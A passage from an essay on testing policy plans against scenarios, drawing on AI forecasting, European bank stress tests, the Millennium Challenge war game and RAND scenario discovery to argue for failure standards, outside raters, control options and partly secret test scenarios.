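Poudyal's audit is the clearest example of a test that its subject could fail, and in most cases the subject did fail. The Centre for Future Generations started with over forty measures, about as many as there were weak plans in the calculation above. Its measures weren't necessarily weak, but when a panel picks the best scorers from a list that long, some of them probably scored well by luck, especially if the panel's scenarios share assumptions.

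The AI Futures Project has something like a failure standard, treating it as "a big red flag" when an author can't write a plausible scenario in which a proposal solves the hard problems. The standard is easy to meet, but the project partly makes up for that by asking outside reviewers to find points where the author is still confused, and by inviting challenges such as "what if alignment is much harder than the author expects?"

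Assumptions about the speed of AI progress may be the most dangerous ones for AI scenarios to share. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but even he predicted that models would score just 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

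A team that relied on such forecasts might write four scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research in 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2045. Although the dates span 16 years, all four scenarios assume that automation can't come before 2029. A safety programme that starts in January 2027 and takes two years would be ready in time in every one. If automation comes in early 2028, the programme will be a year late, and the team will have had no warning from the test.

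An easy precaution is to include one scenario faster than any forecast the team finds convincing. The team should also keep a slow scenario, because 18 months of errors in one direction don't show that the next error will be in the same direction.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Deliberately searching for scenarios that break a plan has the best support. RAND used scenario discovery to do this for a Californian water plan, and the revised plan failed in far fewer simulated futures. The mortgage study also supports this approach, because changing the price path exposed a shortfall that did not appear under OFHEO's scenario. Lempert lists bias, inconsistency and a lack of connection to the decision among the common faults of scenarios that experts choose by judgement. This evidence shows that a search can find real weaknesses, but it does not show that organisations do better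 in practice afterwards.

A workshop can do a simple version of this search without a computer. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says the limitation of wind-tunnelling is confirmation bias, and advises participants to ask what may "break" the policy. Every plan fails in some future, so a team should decide beforehand how plausible a breaking scenario must be to require a change to the plan.

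Bank stress tests offer some evidence for using outside raters. The 2011 test found no shortfall at Slovenia's two largest banks. In 2013, after a new test and a review of the quality of their assets, the government had to put €1,551 million into one and €870 million into the other. The economy had two years to deteriorate in between, so closer checking explains only part of the difference. Outside raters should also have no stake in the result. National supervisors came from outside the banks, but their governments had reasons to want the banks to pass.

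Writing the failure standard first takes little work, and the case for it is mostly logical. Officials could write that the reporting rule fails if, in any scenario, the regulator would learn of fewer than half of serious incidents within a week. Anyone could then see whether they had changed the standard afterwards. Poudyal's audit shows that fixing the rules in advance is practical, but it doesn't show how much difference this made, because nobody scored the same documents without fixed rules.

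A team can also include a known bad option as a control. For example, it could disguise a rule that has already failed, such as the 2022 American limit on how fast exported AI chips exchange data, and see whether the raters find the loophole. One control isn't enough, because raters who miss half of all bad options would still catch it half the time, whereas they would catch five out of five only 3% of the time. None of the tests described here used such a control, so only this arithmetic supports the idea.

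The evidence on publication is mixed. In 2011 the European Banking Authority published about 3,200 data points, up from 149 the year before, which let outsiders apply the losses on government debt that the official scenario had left out. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report only in 2024, eleven years after a request to declassify it. Military planners outside the programme could have used the report's criticisms much sooner.

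But OFHEO published every equation of its test in advance, and Frame and colleagues think this let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take risks that the model didn't capture. An AI developer that knew every scenario in a government's test could similarly prepare for those scenarios and neglect other risks. Regulators should therefore publish the results, data and rejected options after each test, but keep some of the next test's scenarios secret.

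### If a test only confirms the plan

People who run these exercises can reply that finding bad plans isn't the only purpose. In the first four months of 2011, the European banks in the test raised about €50 billion of capital, which left them better able to absorb losses even though the test was flawed. Enria noticed a cluster of board meetings just before the April deadline, which suggests that the banks acted because they were afraid of failing the test.

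Millennium Challenge had useful by-products too. Kernan's command spent about $500,000 on a system that let a commander aboard an aircraft plan an operation together with more than 400 people on the ground, and another general was already adopting it. Officials who spend a day on AI scenarios may also learn whom to call in a crisis, or discover that two departments mean different things by "incident".

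These are good reasons to hold an exercise, but they are not evidence that the plan works. A shared understanding can also be wrong. In 2011 banks and supervisors in 21 countries used one agreed scenario in which every government paid its debts, and their agreement didn't make the scenario safer to rely on. If a team can't name a result that would have counted against its plan, it should report the session as training and leave out the rating.
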